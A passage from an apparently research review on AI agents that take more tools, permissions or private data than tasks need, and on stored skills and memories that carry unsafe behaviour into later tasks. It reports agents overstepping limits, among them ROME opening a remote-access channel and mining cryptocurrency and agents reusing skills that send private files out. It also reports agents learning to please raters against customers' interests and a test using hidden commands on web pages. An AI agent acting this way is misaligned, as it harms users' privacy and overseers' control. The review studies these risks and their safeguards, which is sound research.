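The researchers wrote precise, moderately specific and vague versions of each of 240 requests, keeping the minimal set the same, which gave 720 tasks. Models kept almost exactly to the minimum when the request was precise, but made about 2.7 times as many calls as necessary when it was vague. They also made more extra calls when they had more tools available, though this effect levelled off at about 24 tools.

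People who reviewed 340 of the extra calls judged 71 per cent unwanted, 17 per cent neutral and 12 per cent wanted. The unwanted share was 93 per cent for precise requests and 64 per cent for vague ones. The benchmark therefore counts as excess some help that users would have liked, especially when their requests were vague.

Giving models a list of exactly the permitted tools almost eliminated the excess, but whoever writes the list must already know which tools belong on it. When the list included extra tools, models used more of them roughly in proportion to the number added. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that needs no such list, in which the model justifies each planned call from the user's words and then removes those it cannot justify. On moderate and vague requests, this reduced the number of calls from 2.28 to 1.68 times the minimum, but the share of necessary tools that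 the model called also fell, from 94 to 89 per cent. Most of the reduction in calls came from the removal step. When models only had to justify their calls, they made slightly more.

A single call can also return more data than the task needs. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined the data that agents received during 1,182 simulated tasks in 16 areas, including healthcare, finance and education. In one task, an agent that needs two laboratory results can request only those two fields or use an asterisk to request the patient's whole record, which also contains a national identity number and home address. Other tasks test whether the agent opens an unrelated file, loads years of records when it needs one day's, or reads a document marked confidential.

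The agents acquired private information they did not need in 6.8 per cent (Llama-3.2-3B) to 52.0 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4) of cases. Agents that completed more tasks tended to acquire unnecessary data more often, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. But an agent can complete nearly as many tasks while taking unnecessary data much less often. GPT-5.1 completed 85.7 per cent of tasks and took unnecessary data in 20.6 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 86.5 per cent and took unnecessary data two and a half times as often. All ten agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

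Under the study's strict standard, data was necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it, so checking an answer against a second file counts as excess. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid the kinds of acquisition being tested, rates of unnecessary acquisition for five agents fell by 24 to 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still took unnecessary data in 36.5 per cent of cases, down from 48.2 per cent.

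### Whether the extra tools help

An agent may have good reason to take more than the minimum if it cannot tell in advance which tools it will need. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, put a price on each tool and studied how many an agent should receive before it starts. The value of a set of tools *A* is

U(A) = 1 − λ × (total cost of the tools in A)

if it contains every tool the task requires. If it lacks even one, the 1 becomes 0 but the agent still pays for the tools it has. The number λ sets how much costs matter. If λ is 0.12 and each tool costs 1, a sufficient set of four tools is worth 0.52, while a sufficient set of seven is worth only 0.16.

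In their method, a language model first ranks the tools by how likely they are to be necessary. A separate program then goes down the list and decides where to stop. If it looked only one tool ahead, it should add the next tool only if the chance that this tool completes the required set is at least λ times its cost, or 12 per cent in the example. But this rule stops too early if two tools are still missing, because neither is any use without the other. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the next two tools will together complete the set, adding both gains 0.5 at a cost of 0.24. The program therefore compares stopping now with the best result it could reach further down the list. Hassoon and Dredze's short-sighted planners failed for a similar reason, since the first tool they needed to build gave them no immediate benefit.

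Feng and colleagues tested the method with an agent doing simulated customer service for a shop. With all seven tools for looking up information, the agent succeeded in 58 per cent of tasks. With an average of 4.4 tools chosen by the program, it succeeded in 67 per cent, and with 4.3 tools chosen by a simpler version, in 64 per cent. Neither difference from full access was statistically significant, and the smaller sets could still be somewhat worse. Removing a tool that the task required reduced success to 24 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for agents that had exactly the required tools.

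In this experiment, the program rather than the agent selected the smaller set of tools. A language model ranked the tools using the task and the tool descriptions, but not the prices. The experiment suggests that the extra tools were of little use, but it does not show whether an agent would decline them if given their prices.

### Why agents take too much

In most of these tests, taking extra authority or data had no downside for the agent unless the researchers added an instruction against it. If the off-road equipment were free, the courier would take it to avoid even a tiny risk of a blockage. Even a weak reason can therefore be enough to make agents often take more than they need. Possible reasons are convenience, a misreading of what the user wants, training that rewards helpfulness, and precaution.

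Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that convenience leads models to choose broader tools. They made the broader tools easier to call. To count the messages in an email folder, for example, a model must name the folder and the account, while a tool that summarises the whole inbox needs neither. Gemini 3 Flash's fail rate was 4.5 per cent for straightforward requests and 97.8 per cent when a broader tool was more convenient. These were different requests, so something besides convenience could explain part of the gap. A model may also choose the broader tool because it does not know the folder's name, rather than to save effort.

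The extra calls in *OVERACT* meant more work for the models, so convenience does not explain them. Uncertainty about what the user wanted fits the results better, since models rarely exceeded the minimum when the request was precise. But if they had simply misunderstood the request, restating the user's intention before acting should have helped. With this step, the models still made 1.74 times as many calls as necessary, about the same as without it. Asking the user for clarification reduced the figure to 1.09, although models then made fewer of the necessary calls, partly because the benchmark recorded a question as no call.

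The same study offers an explanation based on helpfulness. Let *c*⁻ be the cost of leaving out a necessary tool and *c*⁺ the cost of making an unnecessary call. An agent that wants to minimise its expected cost should call a tool if the probability that the task requires it is above

τ = c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If failing to call a tool it needs is four times as bad as making an unnecessary call, an agent should call any tool that it has more than a 20 per cent chance of needing. Training could produce this behaviour if the people or programs scoring answers penalise missing information more than unnecessary access. Vague requests would then lead to more calls, because the agent would have a moderate chance of needing more of its tools.

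Zhang and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have established, that training for helpfulness causes the excess. Their results fit this explanation, but some would fit others too. For example, making the models' choices more or less random had no detectable effect on the excess, which counts against random error as the cause but does not show that training for helpfulness is responsible. A stronger test would compare versions of one model before and after such training, as Alparslan and colleagues did when they looked for instrumental reasoning at different stages of training.

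Precaution has the least evidence. *OVERACT* classified about 21 per cent of the extra calls as anticipatory, meaning that they retrieved information the user might ask for next. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing preparation for a future need. But the paper used fixed rules to classify the calls, and such rules cannot establish why a model made them. An agent may retrieve a card's details because it expects another question or because the details seem related to the first one.

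The agents in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* escalated more when tools became unreliable, which may look like precaution, but they used the stronger tools immediately, to finish a task that had already run into trouble. A precautionary agent would obtain the stronger tool before the first failure, and GPT-5.2 rarely chose one at that stage. None of the experiments included the late-fee test described earlier, in which the researcher changes only how much the agent loses if it turns out to lack a capability.

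### Excess in one task and accumulation over many

These experiments measure what an agent takes during one task. Each new task starts with a fresh set of tools and data, so even an agent that takes too much every time cannot accumulate capabilities across tasks, and it would gain nothing by keeping them.

An agent that takes unnecessary permissions accumulates them only if the organisation lets it keep them after the task. Suppose an agent makes an over-privileged choice in 9.7 per cent of tasks, as GPT-5.2 did, and keeps the extra permission each time. If the tasks are independent, the agent has an 87 per cent chance of holding at least one unnecessary permission after 20 tasks. If permissions expire at the end of each task, its chance of holding one during any given task stays at 9.7 per cent.

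*PrivacyPeek* includes a test of whether agents disclose sensitive information after a task. The researchers turned off the agent's tools and asked it for a sensitive fact, leaving all the text from the task in its working context, where the model could still read it. Agents that had taken unnecessary data disclosed the protected information between 79 and 93 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Agents sometimes also disclosed protected information when the researchers had not detected them taking unnecessary data, so disclosure alone does not prove that an agent took too much. The test covers only one further question in the same session, so it does not show that an agent would keep the data for another job.

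Some capabilities that agents acquire outside benchmarks could last longer than those they acquire within them. During training, ROME opened a remote-access channel and mined cryptocurrency, neither of which involved choosing too strong a tool from a menu. *Let It Flow* explains that the developers ran each task in its own sandbox, an isolated environment intended to stop a failure in one task from affecting others. But a connection to an outside machine, or cryptocurrency held elsewhere, could in principle outlast the task that produced it.

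Benchmarks may also be too small to detect such behaviour. ROME's developers trained it on more than a million trajectories, which are records of an agent's actions and their results. If an agent does something once in 100,000 attempts, a million attempts will contain about ten examples, but a benchmark of 544 tasks has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing one.

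## Whether stored capabilities later change behaviour

Suppose the courier's contract has ended and it still owns the off-road equipment it bought for 12. It then receives one new delivery. Driving by road, the ordinary method, costs 3. Driving off-road costs 1, but the route crosses private land. A courier without the equipment would have to pay 12 + 1 = 13 to go off-road, so it takes the road. A courier that already has the equipment pays 1 and crosses the land. Both want to make the delivery at the lowest cost, and they behave differently only because one has already paid for the equipment.

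Driving off-road saves 2 per delivery, so a courier without the equipment would buy it only if it expected more than six deliveries of this kind. If there are fewer than six, whether the courier trespasses depends entirely on what it already owns. Someone who tested the courier before it had the equipment would see it always keep to the road, and would wrongly expect it to do the same later.

The choice also depends on how the courier's goal treats trespassing, which has no cost in these figures. If the courier counts the harm to the landowner as a cost of more than 2, it takes the road with or without the equipment. If it has the equipment and cares only about a possible fine of 20, it takes the road only when the chance of being fined is above 10 per cent. Leaving the landowner out of the goal doesn't affect the choice when the off-road method costs 13, but it does when the method costs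 1.

Reversibility also affects whether the courier uses the shortcut. If someone offered more than 2 for the equipment before the delivery, and the courier expected no other use for it, the courier would sell it and take the road. A courier that cannot sell the equipment has no such reason to give up the shortcut.

A change of goal could produce the same behaviour. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by taking the equipment away. A courier that had crossed the land only because it was the easiest route would go back to the road. If it started looking for other ways to cross the land, something else about it must have changed.

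### What reuse requires

For a stored capability to affect a later task, it must persist until that task, the agent must retrieve it, it must fit the task, and it must change what the agent does. If each of these four conditions holds 80 per cent of the time when the previous ones do, the capability changes what the agent does in only about 41 per cent of the tasks where it could.

A stored skill can stop working when something it relies on is no longer available. *EvoTER* (2026) tested a robot agent with a fixed library of skills on ten simulated tasks, with five attempts at each. The agent succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts with all its tools, 50 per cent without its perception tools and 40 per cent without its planning tools. It could make new plans with its remaining tools, but these plans did not fully make up for the missing tools.

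Agents also differ in how often they consult what they have stored. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) analysed 7,040 tasks performed by 20 models in 18 changing environments. Four models it compares in detail made 13 to 14 calls per task to tools that examine or act on the current environment. However, GPT-5.4 looked up records of earlier tasks only 0.14 times per task, while GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times. The same records would therefore probably affect the two models' behaviour to different degrees.

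A retrieved skill may not suit the task. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that skills fail when agents retrieve the wrong one, use one in the wrong context or follow one too rigidly. A skill can also lose its value as circumstances change. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) gives examples from a working software agent, whose history included checks that no longer applied to anything it did.

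Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, offers a precise way to decide whether earlier work helps with a present task. Take two states of a system, r⁺ and r⁻, that differ in only one component, such as whether a chess engine has its book of opening moves. Let *w* be the least work the system needs to reach a given standard on a given task, with the same limit on outside help in both states. The component saves

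Δ = w(r⁻) − w(r⁺).

Sunehag credits the saving to earlier work if the system produced the component before the present task, the component persisted without anyone supplying it again, and Δ is positive. If we use cost as a measure of work, the courier's equipment meets these conditions on the new delivery, where it saves 3 − 1 = 2. The 12 that the courier originally paid is relevant to a separate question, how much work it takes to acquire a capability.

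This definition covers both resources that an agent builds for the future and by-products of earlier tasks, so reuse in this sense is not evidence of precaution. Because the definition concerns the least work that would be enough, a tool can satisfy it even if the agent usually overlooks the tool. For systems that act partly at random, Sunehag compares the work needed to succeed with a given reliability. A stored resource that raised the success rate from one attempt in ten to four in ten would reduce the attempts needed for a 90 per cent chance of success from 22 to five.

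### When a stored artifact does not become a capability

Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, studied how stored experience can fail to make an agent more capable. They used Gomoku, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and the first to get five in a row wins. An artifact, in their terms, is anything an agent writes from experience and keeps for later, such as notes, skills or program code. They check for five properties in order:

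1. The artifact exists and forms part of the agent's decisions.
2. It changes the agent's actions by more than chance would.
3. The changed actions are better for the task.
4. No other part of the system cancels a benefit that the agent has already secured.
5. Later versions of the system add benefits without losing earlier ones.

They say a capability has formed once the artifact improves the agent's actions and nothing else in the system cancels a secured benefit. They tested three self-improvement methods, all with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each method showed the usual signs of success, in that it stored artifacts, changed its play and improved on some measure, but each then failed at a different point.

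Reflexion, which writes notes about past games, did not choose better moves. On 1,756 board positions, the notes changed between 60 and 78 per cent of its moves, while 47 per cent of moves differed between two runs without notes. With notes, its share of good moves rose from 8.0 per cent to between 9.2 and 10.3 per cent, but only because it made fewer illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point. Among its legal moves, the share of good ones fell from 16.0 per cent to between 11.6 and 14.5 per cent.

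Voyager, which writes skills as small programs, lost all 20 games against a computer opponent because its programs worked badly together. In each game, it reached a position where it could win in one move but didn't make that move. It had code that could recognise a winning move and a skill that built up the threats leading to one. However, the program that chose between skills first checked whether Voyager needed to block the opponent, and if so, it didn't check for a winning move. The 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they provide less evidence than 20 distinct games would.

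The third method, DGM, rewrites its own game-playing code. One version chose good moves in 522 positions where the original code had not, but lost 139 positions that the original had handled well. It also took all 19 of its chances to win. The next two versions in the main line gained no positions and lost 103 and then 29, while their wins fell to nine out of 20 and then to none. The best evolved version won 19 games against this opponent, one fewer than the original code. DGM therefore gained what the definition counts as new capabilities without getting better at winning.

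The study covers one game and one language model, and Ban and colleagues have not tested their conjecture that the same failures occur elsewhere. But three counterexamples are enough to show that a growing library does not prove an agent can do more. Reflexion's notes also show that stored experience can change behaviour without adding a capability.

### Tools and memories carried into a second task

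*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term *misevolution* for harmful changes in an agent's behaviour that result from its own self-improvement. One experiment gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, and the agent could write and store a tool for it. In the second, careless use of such a tool could cause a security problem. For example, an agent might first write a tool that unpacks archives, then receive an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer.

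Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judged whether the agent handled the second task safely. The eight models tested acted unsafely in 56 to 76 per cent of cases, averaging 65.5 per cent. In about 34.5 per cent of cases, the stored tool itself had a flaw. In another 31 per cent, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the checks that the new situation required. Inspecting tools when agents store them would therefore miss nearly half of the unsafe cases.

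In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal information from customer records, using a fixed list of items such as names and telephone numbers. When the agent later used the tool on medical records, it left in ages and postcodes, which were not on its list but can help identify patients.

These results do not show that storing the tool caused the harm. An agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might have made the same mistake, and the main results do not include that comparison.

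*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 11 models, also with 25 cases. When the second task arrived, the agent received the three stored tools whose descriptions were most similar to the task and decided whether to use one. Agents reused a tool with an unsafe result in between 24 per cent of cases (GPT-5.2) and 56 per cent (Gemini-3-Pro).

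The report also gives a rate of zero for every model before self-improvement. But the measure counts a case only if the agent reuses a stored tool, so an agent with no stored tools would score zero no matter how carelessly it behaved. The comparison therefore does not show that the agents would have been safe without their tools.

Both groups did run a meaningful comparison for memory. They gave models records of earlier conversations in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including how well people had received each action, and then gave them a new request. In Shao and colleagues' version, models responded unsafely in about 72 per cent of cases on average with these records and in none without them. Many had learned to do whatever had pleased people before, even when it was against the interests of the customer or the business. However, the researchers wrote the records themselves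 in the main version of the test, so the test shows how models respond to misleading experience but not how often they would acquire it.

Liu and colleagues found that the effect varied by area. In customer service, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from zero without the records to 100 per cent with them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5's was zero in both conditions. In sales, ten of the 11 models responded unsafely in 40 to 80 per cent of cases without any records, so memory explains only part of their unsafe behaviour.

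A single experience can sometimes cause most of the change in an agent's behaviour. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. It had mistaken a high rating for evidence that it had done its job well. The courier that bought equipment after a blockage on its first day also acted on one event, but it drew a reasonable conclusion from the evidence it had.

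### The same tasks with and without skill learning

To find out whether storing skills causes harm, researchers need to compare agents that store them with agents that do the same tasks and store nothing. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, using 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated between three harmful tasks and three related harmless ones until it had included nine of each, then ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers erased all files and conversations after every task, so only the skill library could carry information from one task to the next.

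In one of their examples, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, when asked for the standard scripts, the agent follows the saved skill and sends the files again, although nobody has asked it to. Without the skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of four agent programs and several methods for learning skills. All four programs used the language model MiniMax-M2.7. For each combination, they recorded separately whether it wrote an unsafe skill, retrieved one in a new session and caused harm there.

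| Step | Combinations in which it happened |
|---|---|
| Wrote at least one unsafe skill | 21 of 21 |
| Retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session | 19 of 21 |
| Caused harm in the new session | 15 of 21 |

When the agents learned no skills, they caused almost no harm in the new session. One learning method, EvoSkill, led to harm in 25 to 31 per cent of the new tasks, depending on the agent. Another, SkillOpt, led to no harm with any of the four agents. With one agent, SkillOpt wrote unsafe skills that could apply to many tasks, but the agent never retrieved them. The presence of unsafe skills in an agent's library is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the agent will do.

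In a second comparison, the researchers replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones but left skill learning on. Average harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent, while the agents completed about as much of their work. This suggests that most of the harm came from the agents' experience, and that storing skills allowed it to spread to later tasks.

Reuse could help and harm at the same time. Learning skills raised the number of harmless tasks completed during the learning period in 15 of the 21 combinations, and raised the rate of harm on the harmful tasks in 17. In 12 of the 15 combinations that caused harm in the new session, the agent also completed more of its work in that session than it did without skills. The courier's shortcut likewise makes the delivery easier and harms the landowner.

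The researchers also varied the amount of harmful experience for two of the combinations. Average harm in the new session was 16.0 per cent after no harmful tasks, 35.3 per cent after three and 41.3 per cent after nine. Most of the increase came with the first three tasks. But the 16.0 per cent starting figure is much higher than the 1.5 per cent in the comparison with harmless experience, so the size of these increases is uncertain.

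None of these rates estimates how often such harm occurs in ordinary use. Mao and colleagues built the tasks around three types of vulnerability and kept only types in which learning from a harmful task had already produced an unsafe skill or caused harm in a later task. They also checked that an agent without skills handled the harmless tasks safely. This makes the skills' effect easier to see, but it leaves out tasks on which agents would have caused harm without the skills.

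### Whether safeguards stop harmful reuse

The simplest safeguard is to tell models to treat memories as references and decide independently. Shao and colleagues found that this reduced unsafe responses from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent on average in the tests based on past conversations. For reused tools, they proposed scanning each tool before storing it and having a language model check it again in each new situation, but they did not test this.

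When Liu and colleagues reminded agents that stored tools might be unsafe, the average rate of unsafe reuse across ten models fell from about 43 to 35 per cent. Half of this improvement came from Gemini-3-Pro, whose rate fell from 56 to 16 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at 40 per cent, and Kimi-K2's rose from 40 to 52 per cent, a difference of only three cases out of 25.

Mao and colleagues built a safeguard called SafeEvolve that acts both when the agent writes a skill and when it retrieves one. A language model rates each new skill for risk and marks the unsafe parts, and a second step deletes or narrows them. When the agent looks for skills, the system favours those that have been useful and carry little risk. It retires skills that have been involved in too much harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also checks that an edited skill still works on harmless tasks before replacing the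 original.

The researchers compared these systems with two existing security tools for the agent program OpenClaw. They also tested a version of SafeEvolve that considered only how useful a skill was. The results are averages over two skill-learning methods.

| Safeguard | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
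| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SafeEvolve, usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw (existing tool) | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper (existing tool) | 7.3% | 59.3% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but its agents completed the least work. SecureClaw did better than SafeEvolve-UP on both measures. Each figure comes from 150 tasks, so the rates of harm for these three differ by only one or two tasks. SafeEvolve was clearly better than SecureClaw at keeping unsafe skills out of use. Its agents retrieved an unsafe skill in 8.7 per cent of new tasks, compared with 24.7 per cent under SecureClaw.

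Retiring skills seems to cause much of the drop in completed harmless tasks under SafeEvolve. When the researchers turned this step off, agents completed 60.7 per cent of these tasks instead of 40.7 per cent, while harm rose only from 4.0 to 5.3 per cent. A skill that contains one unsafe step may also contain a procedure that later tasks need. SafeEvolve-UP therefore suspends doubtful skills before retiring them, which keeps the decision reversible for a while.

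### Evidence that reuse helps

The clearest evidence that specific stored skills cause later success comes from simulated movement. In *SPIRE*, Jia, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in three settings: moving a point to a target, positioning an arm with three joints, and holding a body still against a hidden force. Each controller learned tasks A, B and X in turn, then faced a new task, C, that combined A and B. For example, if A required moving right and B required moving up, C required moving diagonally. A matched controller with no earlier experience started directly on C.

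Across 24 pairs, experienced controllers needed an average of 66 interactions with the environment to reach the required standard, about 40 per cent fewer than the 109.25 that fresh ones needed. To check which skills were responsible, the researchers copied each experienced controller at the start of C and undid the learning in selected stored skills. Undoing the skills from A and B together lowered early performance in every run, with average drops of between 0.24 and 0.46 in the three settings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Undoing either skill alone also lowered it in every run. Undoing the skill from X, which did not fit the new task, had no effect.

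This experiment meets Sunehag's conditions more closely than the tool-reuse tests do, because the copies differ only in the stored skill. It also tests separately whether a controller keeps a skill and whether it benefits from it. Controllers trained with several of the other learning methods that Jia and colleagues tested still performed well when they returned to A, but on average they learned C more slowly than fresh controllers did.

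The saving on C would not have justified the practice by itself. Tasks A, B and X took 1,920 interactions, and the experienced controllers saved about 43 on C. An agent that had practised only to prepare for tasks like C would have to learn about 45 of them to save as many interactions as it had used in practice. The controllers had to learn the earlier tasks anyway, so the benefit on C required no extra practice. The researchers had also designed C to combine A and B, and real tasks seldom match stored skills so closely.

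Stored experience can also make agents safer. Liu and colleagues let agents use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours and change their own instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tested the models with 30 web pages containing hidden commands. The attacks succeeded less often against all four. The success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent for Qwen3-32B, but by only about 3 points for MiniMax-M2.1, a difference of one attack. The researchers attribute the improvement to the many discussions of security on the network, so an agent exposed to different discussions might have learned something else.

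### Whether the stored skills were surplus

In nearly all these experiments, the agent had already used the capability before storing it. Agents in the tool-reuse tests wrote their tools for the first task, those in Mao and colleagues' experiment wrote skills from procedures they had just carried out, and Jia and colleagues' controllers had practised A and B at length. None of these agents had acquired a skill in case it became useful later, so any skills that became surplus did so only after they had been used.

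*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) describes a possible exception. Its agents carry out exploratory tasks alongside their main task, then turn the records of both into skills. A stored skill may therefore include something the agent found while exploring but did not need for its main task. The agent later chooses among its skills from short descriptions and a few images, so it could retrieve such a skill even if it had never relied on it before.

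The courier's choice about the private land does not depend on why it acquired the equipment, so the experiments on reuse are relevant to surplus capabilities even though they did not begin with any.

But they probably overstate how often an agent would reuse something it had never needed. A system such as SafeEvolve favours skills with a record of success, which an unused skill lacks. The agent may also not have learned when to apply it. Lampinen and colleagues' maze agents were much worse at finding objects they had only passed than objects they had practised finding. However, an unused tool may contain flaws that earlier use would have revealed, so it could be more dangerous when an agent does use it.

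A limited search found no study that varies how uncertain an agent's environment is, or how easily the agent can undo an acquisition, and then tracks both the agent's stored capabilities and its later behaviour. The closest study of experience is by Mao and colleagues, who varied the number and timing of harmful tasks and recorded both the skill library and later behaviour. However, their agents did not have to decide whether a skill was worth acquiring, because the learning method updated the library after every three tasks.

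Two other studies cover different parts of the sequence. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* changed agents' environments during a series of tasks. Agents averaged 10.7 rounds of tool use per task before a change, 12.7 on the first task it affected, and 11.2 by the fourth. They were responding to a change that had already happened, and the results do not show whether they prepared for the next one. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) gives agents several sets of tools that do the same job but differ in reliability, and the agents must learn from success and failure which set works. The test involves uncertainty and more tools than a task needs, but the researchers supply all the tools at the start, so the agents never have to decide whether to acquire a spare.
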